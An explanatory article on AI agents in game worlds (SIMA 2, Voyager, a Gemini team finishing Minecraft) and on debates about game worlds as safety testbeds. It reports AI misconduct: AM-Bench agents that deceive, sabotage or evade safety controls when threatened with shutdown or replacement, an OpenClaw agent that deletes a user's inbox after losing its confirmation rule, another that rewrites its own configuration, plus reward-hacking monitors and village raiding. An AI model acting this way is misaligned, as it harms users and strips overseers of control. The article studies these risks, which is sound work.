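SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The first SIMA's 31% is not comparable with its 2024 scores. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says the new tests are much harder and cover more worlds.

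The human players had experience with the games but faced the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They lost time to slow connections and inattention at the start, and did better when the researchers removed the limits. So the six-point gap partly reflects how well people cope with very short tests. The agent was close to people at handling objects, but clearly behind at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, requires approaching from downwind and striking quickly. If the deer bolts, chasing it takes fast reactions and some luck.

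The SIMA Team then tested the agent in two games it had never trained on: ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, they used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo collection, with 15 starting worlds for each. The first SIMA completed tasks of only two kinds, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, including mining coal and fighting skeletons. An agent could complete a kind of task in some starting worlds and fail it in others, so this result doesn't mean that SIMA 2 succeeded in 52% of its attempts.

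For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. These players got written instructions for the controls and basic rules, but no help with the tasks. The team counted only their first attempts, because people are no longer beginners after two or three tasks in a new game. The players succeeded in roughly 19% of attempts on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

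The 26 out of 50 and the 19% count different things, and the human players attempted only some of the tasks, so the two figures do not show that SIMA 2 beats human beginners at Minecraft. The SIMA Team "caution against over-interpreting any direct comparison" because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by looking in the wrong places.

SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft, but Gemini's training data contains a great deal about the game, including what skeletons and crafting tables are. ASKA, released in 2024, is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game. There, the first SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up an object beside it, while SIMA 2 could search the landscape for a campfire and recognise one.

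Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. According to NYU Tandon, he said that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded, and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks, precise control and complicated scenes, and its memory is short because a longer one would slow it down. Google DeepMind has tried to get around the short memory by having Gemini Pro watch the game, keep notes and give SIMA 2 one instruction at a time. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram. The researchers also report that SIMA 2 can navigate realistic scenes generated by another AI model, and can improve at a new game by practising on tasks that Gemini sets and scores.

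As of August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the version in Moufarek and Bolton's account of the company's work on games. The next world they have in mind is EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have traded, fought and formed alliances in one shared universe for more than twenty years. The research will start in an offline copy, away from the real players.

### What imitation changes for safety

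XLand agents removed their opponents because it helped them score, whereas VPT learned its habits before it received any reward, from people who knew they were playing a game. Baker and colleagues gave one version extra training on recordings of people who had ten minutes to build a simple house. It became much better at making tools, but it also raided villages more often. Minecraft players see nothing wrong with raiding a village, which is a quick way to get supplies. But an agent that learns house-building from them may also learn to treat the neighbours' property as supplies. The BASALT organisers had to tell their builders explicitly not to harm the village.

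Choosing the recordings carefully helps only up to a point. Abi Raad and colleagues left out games with extreme violence, and agreed with their ethics and safety teams on kinds of behavior that would rule a game out. They still included Goat Simulator 3, where most of the quests involve causing havoc, and Teardown, which is about carrying out heists. Neither game is likely to disturb players, but a recording of someone smashing a wall in a game doesn't show that they would never smash a real one.

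Human habits have advantages too. Players normally use the door, and an agent trained on recordings of their play would probably do the same. The Claude model that kept smashing its housemates' windows had not learned the game this way. The penalty that kept VPT close to human play may also discourage some kinds of reward hacking, since it counts against strange tactics even when they score well. This is a guess, because Baker and colleagues added the penalty to preserve skills, and they measured which items the agent obtained, not how it behaved while obtaining them.

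SIMA also takes its goals from instructions. An operator can redirect the agent with a sentence, whereas VPT would need new rewards and more training. In the research worlds, some tests interrupted one task with another instruction to check that SIMA switched. Researchers can also study how an agent misunderstands instructions, which isn't possible with XLand's coded goals.

But an instruction usually specifies what to do and very little about how, so the agent fills in the rest from what players tend to do. Making the agent follow instructions more closely, as SIMA's guidance technique does, doesn't solve this. If "hurry to the ship" makes an agent slightly less inclined to walk around someone's crops, the technique will make it even less inclined to do so.

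Sometimes the instruction itself is the problem. One task that Abi Raad and colleagues wrote for SIMA was to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", and an agent that leaves the worker alone fails it.

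## How language-model agents play Minecraft by writing programs

Some agents play Minecraft by writing programs, whereas VPT and SIMA use the same keys and mouse as a person. The programs usually use Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling a player from code. It lets them look up the blocks and creatures around the player, find a particular kind of block within milliseconds, and make the player walk, dig, build, fight, craft or open chests.

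Large language models are well suited to playing Minecraft through Mineflayer, a software library, because they can write code. In 2023, researchers at NVIDIA and several universities used Mineflayer to build an agent called Voyager. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents had used the same library to finish the game.

### One task in Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft without further training. The version it used couldn't process images, so the harness described the player's situation in text: the inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, the type of landscape, the time of day, health, hunger and position. GPT-4 proposed its own tasks one at a time, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

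Crafting a stone shovel is one of the examples that Wang and colleagues give. First, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, writes general advice on how to do it. The harness uses this advice to search a library of programs that worked on earlier tasks, and picks the five whose descriptions are closest in meaning. GPT-4 receives these programs, along with a list of Mineflayer functions and some simpler ones that the researchers wrote. One of the researchers' functions, `mineBlock`, finds blocks of a given kind within 32 blocks of the player, then walks the player over to collect them. GPT-4 writes a plan and then a program.

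The first program fails with messages that the player needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 gets these messages and its old code, then writes a new version that counts the player's sticks and planks and makes or collects whatever is missing.

GPT-4, in a separate role as critic, then receives the task and the player's current state and judges whether the player has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to do differently. Once the critic confirms that the inventory contains a stone shovel, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and the harness stores both in the library, where later programs can build on them. After four failed versions, the harness records a failure and GPT-4 proposes another task, though it may return to the shovel later.

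Some programs fail because GPT-4 has made something up. It once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After receiving an error message that there was no such item, it rewrote the program to craft an ordinary wooden axe from acacia planks.

The critic judges success from indirect evidence. One example in its instructions treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player has killed a zombie, though the flesh could have come from an earlier fight. Wang and colleagues also saw the critic miss successes, such as when it did not count a piece of string as evidence that the player had killed a spider. The critic checks only the outcome, so it would pass a program that took the sticks from a villager's chest.

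Voyager was also less free to choose its tasks than its aim suggests. The critic had no view of the game world, so the instructions ruled out building, planting and trading, which are hard to confirm from the player's status. They also ruled out making a shelter at night, because the player was supposed to be exploring. If the player died, it came back with all its belongings, so recklessness had little consequence. These choices made sense for measuring exploration, but they removed many situations that a safety researcher would want to study.

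### How well Voyager worked

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose language-model agents, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It needed an average of 6 rounds to make a wooden tool, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, while ReAct and Reflexion never made one. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, though in just one of its three runs.

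Voyager's reported 15-fold gain in speed is a rough estimate, because each agent had only three runs and AutoGPT's results varied widely. Wang and colleagues didn't compare Voyager directly with agents like VPT, because those agents have to work out from the screen information that Voyager gets from Mineflayer.

Voyager also attempted four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass and filling a bucket with lava, starting in a new world with an empty inventory. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, while AutoGPT succeeded in none. Without its library of stored programs, Voyager still succeeded eleven times but usually needed more rounds. With Voyager's library, AutoGPT succeeded four times. On these tasks, the library mostly saved time, and the rest of Voyager's method accounted for most of its advantage.

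The researchers then removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see how many different items it would find:

| Change | Effect on the number of items found |
|---|---|
| Choose tasks at random from a list of items Voyager had obtained | 93% fewer |
| Use GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the programs | Less than a fifth as many |
| Remove the critic | 73% fewer |
| Remove the library of stored programs | Progress levelled off in the later stages |

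Random tasks lowered performance so much because an agent wastes attempts when it tries to make iron armour before it has a pickaxe. Without the critic, Voyager had no signal for when to move on and when to try again. So in 2023, a language model needed a lot of help from its harness to make steady progress in Minecraft, and even with that help it rarely reached diamonds.

### Four agents and a dragon

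In Scientific American, Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, called killing the Ender Dragon an even bigger goal for AI than finding diamonds. To reach the dragon, players must cross two other dimensions and collect rare items from dangerous places.

Faldor and colleagues gave four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon this goal in a one-paragraph instruction. The agents had the standard Mineflayer library and its add-on for planning walking routes, but no instructions on how to play, stored skills, task list or assigned roles. Each controlled one player in the same randomly generated world, on Easy difficulty. They could talk in the game's chat and write notes in a shared memory.

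They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. These were the main milestones:

| Time (hours:minutes) | Milestone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0:06 | Stone tools | Mining iron |
| 0:14 | Iron tools and a bucket | Mining harder materials and carrying liquids |
| 1:04 | Flint and steel | Lighting a portal |
| 1:42 | Nether portal | Entering the Nether, a dimension of fire and lava |
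| 2:57 | Nether fortress | Finding the monsters that drop blaze rods |
| 3:06 | Ender pearls | Making Eyes of Ender |
| 4:17 | Blaze rods | Making Eyes of Ender |
| 10:43 | Eyes of Ender | Finding a stronghold and opening the portal inside |
| 13:17 | Stronghold | Reaching the last portal |
| 13:33 | The End | Fighting the dragon in its own dimension |
| 26:34 | All ten crystals destroyed | Stopping the dragon from healing |
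| 27:14 | Dragon defeated | |

The team of agents had iron tools within 15 minutes, but the final fight against the dragon took nearly 14 hours. The dragon recovers health from crystals, many of them on top of tall towers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the agents eventually reached the crystals by stacking dirt. Once the crystals were gone, the dragon lasted another 40 minutes.

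On average, each player died about once every eleven minutes, usually killed by monsters. Unlike Voyager, these agents dropped their belongings when they died, and recovering a dead teammate's things became a regular team strategy.

The four agents, janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame, divided the work among themselves. Each wrote between 646 and 735 programs, so none of them spent the run merely directing the others. They sent 229 chat messages in total, about one every seven minutes. Gyldenia sent the most (79), and bulicame, which the server credited with the win, sent the fewest (47).

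The shared memory let an agent use what a teammate had learned without first making the same mistake. Voyager's library had a similar purpose, but Voyager's harness determined what to store and when to retrieve it, whereas the Gemini agents managed their own notes.

When agents share information, one agent's error can also mislead the rest of the team. Auratian once relied on its program's success message to announce an event that hadn't happened, and corrected itself two minutes later. Another time, gyldenia pointed out within three minutes that a report didn't fit with a death by fire one second earlier. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many false reports went unnoticed.

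The server log confirms the final victory. Faldor and colleagues also recorded every program, its output, and every chat message. None of the programs used server commands, which can bypass the game's normal rules.

A fifth agent, the Observer, monitored the run for cheating and reward hacking. It found none, and neither did the researchers when they checked a sample of the logs by hand. The logs they didn't check could still contain some, and Faldor and colleagues don't report testing whether the Observer would catch an agent that cheated.

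### What it cost

Before the win, the four agents called the model about 24,000 times, or roughly nine times per program. They processed 1.35 billion tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word) and produced about 16 million tokens of output, a quarter of it reasoning. The model could reuse earlier processing for 91% of the input, making that part much cheaper.

Faldor and colleagues estimate a cost of about $520 at Google's introductory public price, or $1,040 at the standard price. Including the Observer and another day of play after the win, the total was about $810 or $1,620. These figures use list prices, so they may differ from what the run cost Google, and they leave out the researchers' time.

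### What a single run can show

The run shows that a team of language-model agents can pursue one goal for more than a day, through thousands of steps that depend on earlier ones, and reach it without human help. But a single success is weak evidence of how often the same setup would succeed, because a team with a 90% success rate or a 40% success rate could easily have produced it.

This was the first launch the researchers tried, so they didn't pick it from a long series of failures, and a success rate as low as 1% is unlikely. But if the first attempt had failed, they would probably have tried again, and readers might have heard only about a later success. Ten more runs would cost around $5,200 at the introductory price and would give a far better estimate of the agents' reliability.

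Even ten runs of the same setup wouldn't show why it worked. Wang and colleagues removed parts of Voyager one at a time, but nobody has tested the Gemini team in a comparable way, such as with three agents or without the shared memory. Two community projects had already reported defeating the dragon in September 2026. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy. So a team isn't necessary, although that agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other project used a world chosen in advance for fast play and set the difficulty to Peaceful. The Gemini run was the first in which agents finished the game without ready-made tools of this kind or a world chosen in advance.

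Faldor and colleagues list several other limits. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Six server restarts interrupted the game, and 22% of the programs ended in an error.

Gemini 4 Argon also knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the run therefore tests whether a model can turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork, not whether it can master an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2's results in ASKA are more informative about unfamiliar games, though the tasks there were far shorter.

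For safety research, one run can supply examples of behavior but not reliable rates. The logs contain 605 deaths and hundreds of failed programs, but all come from one world and one team whose members were reading each other's notes. If one agent had written down a bad habit early on, its teammates could have repeated the mistake a hundred times, even if it isn't typical of Gemini agents in general.

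### What changes when an agent writes code

*PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to files and a command line, so that it can read, write and run code as it reasons. The Gemini players were general-purpose coding agents of this kind, with the same tools they use for software work. Their work in Minecraft was also much the same. They wrote programs, ran them, read the error messages and fixed the mistakes. This is much closer to how companies use AI agents than pressing keys in response to images, but it doesn't by itself make the players representative of general agents.

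Unlike a failed software test, which a programmer can usually rerun from the same starting point, a Minecraft program that stops halfway has already changed the world and may have left the player in danger, for example in lava.

Writing code also gives the agent information that human players don't have. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including ore behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state. Many Minecraft servers would ban a person who used software to see through rock. Voyager's instructions limited searches to 32 blocks and included "Do not cheat", but the agent could still find hidden blocks within that distance. The Observer's finding that the Gemini agents didn't cheat therefore applies to a version of the game that allows seeing through rock.

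Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. An agent that uses Mineflayer doesn't have to recognise a tree or steer around it. Voyager, for example, could collect several logs with one line of code. Such an agent's failures are therefore more likely to come from bad plans or bugs than from poor perception or control, which helps researchers who mainly want to study its decisions.

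But a list of blocks can omit things that are obvious in a picture. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Voyager's list of nearby blocks contains dirt, water, spruce planks, grass, a dirt path, sugar cane and fern. A person who saw the scene might recognize the planks as the wall of someone's house. If Voyager called `mineBlock` to collect three spruce planks, the function would take any it could find within 32 blocks, including those in the wall. The program would look harmless to anyone reading it, and GPT-4's input might not have shown that the planks were part of a house.

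Researchers need a record of such a program's effects, as well as its code, to find out what it did. *MineCEraft* (2026) tests language models as construction engineers. Its agent also acts through Mineflayer, using a ready-made library of skills, and the researchers use the action logs to reconstruct which blocks it placed and removed, and in what order. A safety researcher could use the same kind of record to check whether the agent removed any blocks from a house.

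Some limits on the Gemini agents didn't depend on their cooperation. Their in-game programs could control only their own player, and couldn't write files or start other software. The researchers could also watch a live dashboard and pause or stop the run at any time. But the agents together produced a new program every 35 seconds on average, too fast for one person to read them all carefully as they ran.

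Faldor and colleagues report that they had no reason to intervene, so the run doesn't show how the agents would have reacted if someone had told them to stop when the dragon was almost dead.

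## Three views on using game worlds as safety testbeds

Researchers could easily test how such a team reacts to an order to stop by giving the order and checking the server log to see whether the agents kept fighting. It is much less clear what a hospital or a bank considering the same model could learn from the result.

Some researchers see open-ended game worlds as a good middle ground between board games and real use. Others would test agents on the kind of work people will give them, such as answering email or handling customer records. A third group thinks open-ended learning is hazardous wherever it takes place. The three groups mostly work on different problems and seldom reply to one another.

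### Game worlds as a middle ground

The BASALT organisers chose Minecraft because they wanted agents to learn from people what to do. A reward formula used to train an agent defines good behavior in every situation the agent could meet, including those the formula's author never imagined. Shah and colleagues would rather the agent treat a reward as one piece of evidence about what people want, alongside demonstrations and people's judgements of which of two attempts is better.

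Researchers can't properly test whether an agent learns a task from human feedback in a world that makes the task obvious, as many Atari games do. Shah and colleagues also cite an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which the agent started with the same reward for everything it did. It still reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright for longer earned more points. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can survive for days without starting to build the house someone asked for. Milani and colleagues say that in most other benchmarks for learning from people, human feedback isn't essential for working out the task.

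Shah and colleagues also had everyday assistants in mind. Suppose Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out before buying it. Nobody can list in advance every situation where an assistant should hesitate, so an AI assistant has to learn from people when to hesitate.

Shah and colleagues hoped that Minecraft agents would eventually follow any instruction on a public server, or work out what other players were building and help, while respecting the server's customs. But they cared most about finding training methods that would work outside the game. Teams in the contest could use almost any method, but they couldn't extract extra data from the game's software, because the real world offers no such data. Shah and colleagues also saw a use for these methods in regulation.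 Lawmakers can't write a formula for "safe" or "fair", but they could require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person means by those words.

Andrzejewski is more interested in testing agents than in training them. He thinks a test simulation should be replicable, understandable, editable and realistic. In his view, Minecraft meets the first three criteria because other people can rerun his experiment (setup takes about five minutes), watch the agent on screen and alter the world. He considers the game realistic because it is three-dimensional and multiplayer, so agents face both spatial and social problems.

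He proposes that developers run an agent in a simulation, study what went wrong, fix it, and repeat until the agent is good enough for real use. His own agent acted too fast for human players to notice a problem and step in, but in a game this leads only to the loss of some blocks.

Andrzejewski's last reason is public awareness. In 2023, most students in his college computer science class thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Few people will read a long chat log, but nearly everyone knows Minecraft and can see when an agent there is doing something strange.

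EleutherAI, a research group known for open-source language models, started its Alignment MineTest project to study a wide range of problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One focus was corrigibility, whether an agent lets its operators change it or shut it down. The researchers hoped to eventually produce failures of corrigibility in ordinary reinforcement learning agents and then develop ways to prevent them.

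The group chose the Minetest engine because Minecraft's code is closed. EleutherAI explains that the usual research version of Minecraft runs on an old Microsoft framework built on top of the game, so adding a feature can mean reverse-engineering layers of old code. With Minetest, researchers can read and change everything, including the physics. The group also planned to let people and agents play together, which would be useful for studying corrigibility because those studies need someone to tell the agent to stop.

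EleutherAI's first agent only chopped wood. Random attempts in Minecraft very rarely earned a reward, so the researchers simplified the agent's controls, kept its digging action always on, and rewarded it for things like being near a tree.

They then examined the trained network to find out how it steered the agent. When they mirrored a screenshot, the agent's preference for turning left or right flipped. It still turned towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings, so it wasn't just heading for dark patches. The researchers found neurons that seemed to detect trees, but they couldn't explain the whole network. They came to think that an agent's behavior is much easier to understand for someone who knows how its world works. This is a reason to study agents in a world with simple, familiar rules, though studying the wood-chopping agent could not teach them anything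 about corrigibility.

Google DeepMind's EVE Online programme is far larger. Fenris Creations (2026), the studio behind the game, formerly CCP Games, announced the partnership in May 2026, along with a minority investment by Google. The research will move from the offline copy of EVE Online to EVE Frontier, a separate game with programmable structures, in which the rules of the world can change. Moufarek and Bolton describe it as a place to study how people and agents can coexist in a lasting world. Google DeepMind would wait until the agents' abilities are mature before considering bringing them into EVE Online itself or EVE Vanguard, a first-person game set in the same universe.

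Hilmar Pétursson, who runs Fenris, hopes this will help people understand how to live alongside AI "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". EVE could show things that a short Minecraft test can't, because its alliances and trade networks can last for years. An agent that cheated a trading partner might still face consequences months later.

Moufarek and Bolton list four abilities an agent needs in EVE: learning new skills without losing old ones, remembering over long periods, planning weeks or even years ahead, and dealing with many others who may cooperate or compete. They don't describe any tests of safe conduct, and the offline copy mainly protects the players. Still, the stages fit the middle-ground idea, since agents meet people only after a period in a closed world and reach the established game last.

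The second stage depends on an unfinished game. Fenris cut jobs twice in November 2026, and The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026) reports that most of the cuts fell on EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard. *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London* (Kerr, 2026) quotes a company statement saying it wanted to give all three games the chance to succeed. It is unclear how the cuts might affect the research.

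### Testing agents in the work they will do

A company that plans to let an agent run its payroll wants to know how the agent will handle that job. Minecraft has no payroll, confidential files or managers, so even perfect conduct in the game doesn't show whether an agent would leak a patient's records or misuse a colleague's password at work. Researchers who build workplace tests therefore try to recreate the setting in which the agent will work, including its tools, its permissions and the sensitive information it can reach.

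Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe 35 scenarios of this kind in *AM-BENCH*. They study agentic misalignment, in which an agent does unrequested harm rather than fail at its goal. They think most earlier tests check only whether a model obeys a plainly harmful request, and that the best-known test of agentic misalignment relies on a few contrived situations. They don't discuss games, but anyone who finds a staged office emergency too artificial would presumably object to a Minecraft scenario too.

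AM-Bench's design draws on the fraud triangle, a model from criminology in which people commit fraud when they are under pressure, see an opportunity, and can justify it to themselves. In AM-Bench, the pressure is a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, a conflict with its original instructions, or the loss of its tools or access to data. The opportunity might be a chance to deceive someone, sabotage a piece of work, or get around a safety control. To assess justification, the researchers examine the agent's written reasoning for signs that it understood the situation and tried to justify what it did.

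In a hypothetical scenario, an agent in a hospital office has to summarise the week's email and draft a schedule. The email includes news that another system will replace the agent on Friday, and a shared document contains the password of the manager who approved the change. Nobody points out either fact to the agent or tells it what to do about them.

Zhang and colleagues wrote one scenario for each combination of five kinds of threat and seven industries, including finance, healthcare and law. They chose industries where people already use AI heavily. They left out the artificial urgency of earlier tests and let the agent discover everything through ordinary tasks, partly so that it would be less likely to suspect a test. Ten models went through each scenario 25 times. The researchers also ran versions without the threat, without the opportunity, or without both. This table shows how often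 five of the models misbehaved:

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

None of the ten models misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. This is a strong argument for realistic tests, because if misconduct depends so heavily on what an agent finds in its inbox, a game world without one may never trigger it. Supporters of game worlds could reply that researchers can put threats and opportunities into Minecraft too.

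They could also point out that AM-Bench is itself a simulation, with imitation office tools and another AI model, GPT-5 mini, judging the results. On a sample of 105 runs, the model's verdicts on misconduct agreed fairly well with a human expert's (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So the two camps disagree mainly about what to simulate, and they partly agree even on that. Andrzejewski recommends simulated hospitals for medical agents and mock market data for trading agents, and offers his Minecraft experiment as an example of the general method.

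According to NYU Tandon, Togelius said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" when discussing whether SIMA 2 might be useful in robotics. The same could be said of office work. An office agent doesn't need quick reflexes and can usually take a minute to think, but it has to handle other people's confidential information and can't reload a saved game after sending the wrong email. A game might therefore fail a good office agent because it reacts slowly, or pass a bad one because the game gave it no incentive to misbehave. NYU's *AI and Video Games* reports that Togelius still considers games the ideal environment for AI research.

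### Open-ended learning as a hazard

Other researchers worry about open-ended systems, which keep producing new behavior, ideas or designs, with no final goal at which they would stop. These are different from open-ended worlds, which offer many possible tasks. An agent that carries out a single instruction in Minecraft isn't an open-ended system. Voyager comes closer, because it kept setting itself new tasks and storing new skills.

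Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a basic tension between creativity and control. Designers reward more or less what they want in ordinary training, whereas in open-ended search they set up conditions and hope something good will emerge, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without deciding what each firm will make. The conditions may not lead to what the designers hoped for, and the agents that emerge may have aims of their own that only roughly match the incentives that produced them.

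Their main example is evolution, which favours survival and reproduction but produced people who want food, love and justice. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. People can also understand where their desires come from and decide to act differently, for instance by using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is best about humanity comes from this freedom. An AI system with the same freedom might set aside the goals its designers gave it, which safety researchers usually try to prevent.

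How well people can steer such processes is an open question. Breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to solve another problem, caused ecological havoc without fixing the original problem.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. Picture an observer who watches a system produce one item after another, such as aircraft designs or new versions of an agent, and tries to predict the items still to come. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. For the system to be open-ended, its products must be novel:

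$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that if the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict will always turn up later. The products must also be learnable:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here, the longer the observer watches, the better the predictions become. Static on a television fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

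By this definition, AdA was open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues say staying open-ended for longer would have required a richer world and a more capable agent. They argue that AI can't surpass people across a wide range of tasks unless it is open-ended, since it would have to keep discovering things nobody knew.

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect open-ended systems to bring new dangers. People may not understand such a system's discoveries well enough to supervise it, or may be unable to steer a process that has no clear goal to adjust. Society may also adapt too slowly. They favour building open-ended systems, but regard solving these problems as a minimum requirement.

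Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, explain why this makes testing harder. Let *R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*) be the harm that evaluators at time *t* expect from a future product *A*, and let ε be the most they will accept. A safety check made at time *t* breaks down if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\ R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

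One product may be acceptable while a later one is not, so a single approval can't cover everything the system will ever do. The formula describes this failure but doesn't prove that it will happen, because a system could produce surprising but harmless things forever. Still, evaluators can't easily rule the failure out when some later products will always be harder to predict.

This is a problem for Andrzejewski's cycle, in which developers test an agent until it is good enough and then deploy it. An agent could pass every test in Minecraft and then keep changing after deployment. Sheth and colleagues want evaluation to continue for as long as the system runs.

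They give two examples from OpenClaw, an agent that people gave access to their email and files. One agent had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the process that condensed it discarded this instruction, and the agent began deleting its user's inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but a test on the first day could have missed both problems.

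Sheth and colleagues also respond to the objection that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not survive in a looser one. Critics also argue that open-ended methods can improve safety, for example by inventing difficult tests for other models. Sheth and colleagues accept this, but warn that the same inventiveness can lead to failures that no test has covered.

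None of this is an argument against Minecraft experiments. Sheth and colleagues count games among the low-stakes areas where more creative exploration may be acceptable, and suggest keeping systems in closed environments while oversight methods improve. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend studying control in systems that are low-stakes but representative. For instance, researchers could run an open-ended process for a while, copy it, and see how far the copies diverge.

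Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term accidents to happen when agents move from simulation to the real world. They suggest rehearsing the move by training agents in a crude simulation and then testing them in a more accurate one.

### Whether better testbeds produce stronger agents

A world that is good for testing agents is usually good for training them too, because it offers a great variety of tasks and the programs that check success can also provide rewards, as in SIMA 2's training. If safety researchers publish thousands of tasks with such checks, companies can use them to build more capable agents, which may hasten the dangers the researchers wanted to study.

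Hughes and colleagues' argument gives this worry some support. If AdA stopped improving partly because its world wasn't rich enough, then building a richer one removes an obstacle to further improvement. They suggest that generating enough tasks may lead to agents that adapt better than any human and can work in the real world.

Supporters of game worlds are open about wanting stronger agents. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, calls games "the perfect training ground for developing and testing AI algorithms" in Fenris Creations' announcement. Moufarek and Bolton think frontier AI needs the abilities that EVE demands, and they want systems that learn at an accelerating rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG* presents the deal as a way to expand what AI can do. In Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian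 Togelius)*, Togelius describes his field as using games to "test AI or develop better AI".

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that their methods could also be used for harm. The same kind of human feedback used to train a language model to summarise well could train it to write hate speech. They expected the benefits to be significantly larger than the harms, but did not estimate the size of either.

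It is hard to say how much any one testbed adds to agents' abilities. Running a finished model in Minecraft, as in the fight against the dragon, doesn't train it, although developers could later train on the logs. Developers also have many other sources of difficult tasks, including software projects and the web. The worry therefore applies much more to the EVE programme, which aims to develop new abilities, than to a small test of whether an agent leaves a village undamaged. Such a test may even help developers make agents more careful.

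### Where the views part

People who hold these views could agree on a good deal if they had answers to four questions:

- How closely do agents in game worlds resemble general agents? Supporters of the middle ground don't need a perfect likeness, only a likeness in whatever a given test is about, such as long tasks or unclear instructions. But AM-Bench suggests that a detail as small as one message in an inbox can change how an agent behaves.
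- Can researchers still measure success and harm cheaply? If they need people to watch every video, a game loses much of its advantage over a simulated office. For agents that keep changing, they would also have to repeat the measurements.
- What have safety experiments in game worlds found so far? New and useful findings would justify some risk of helping to build stronger agents. If the experiments only rediscover faults that researchers already knew from simpler tests, that risk is harder to defend.
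- Does an agent's conduct in a game predict its conduct elsewhere? Someone who is about to give an agent access to a payroll will care about this more than anything else. Those who worry about open-ended learning would also ask whether its conduct today predicts what it will do after another month of learning.

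## How closely these agents resemble general AI agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which read a user's files, write programs and run commands, are probably the closest thing to a general agent in everyday use. The table compares them with the main game agents and with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go engine.

| Agent | Actions | Who sets the goal | Source of knowledge | Length of task | Use of language | Overseer | Strength against people |
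|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go engine (AlphaGo) | Placing a stone | The rules of Go | Professional games and self-play | One game | None | Staff who start and end games | Superhuman |
| XLand agent | Moving, grabbing, using a gadget | A program that generates goals | Trial and error in XLand | Two minutes | None | None | No direct comparison |
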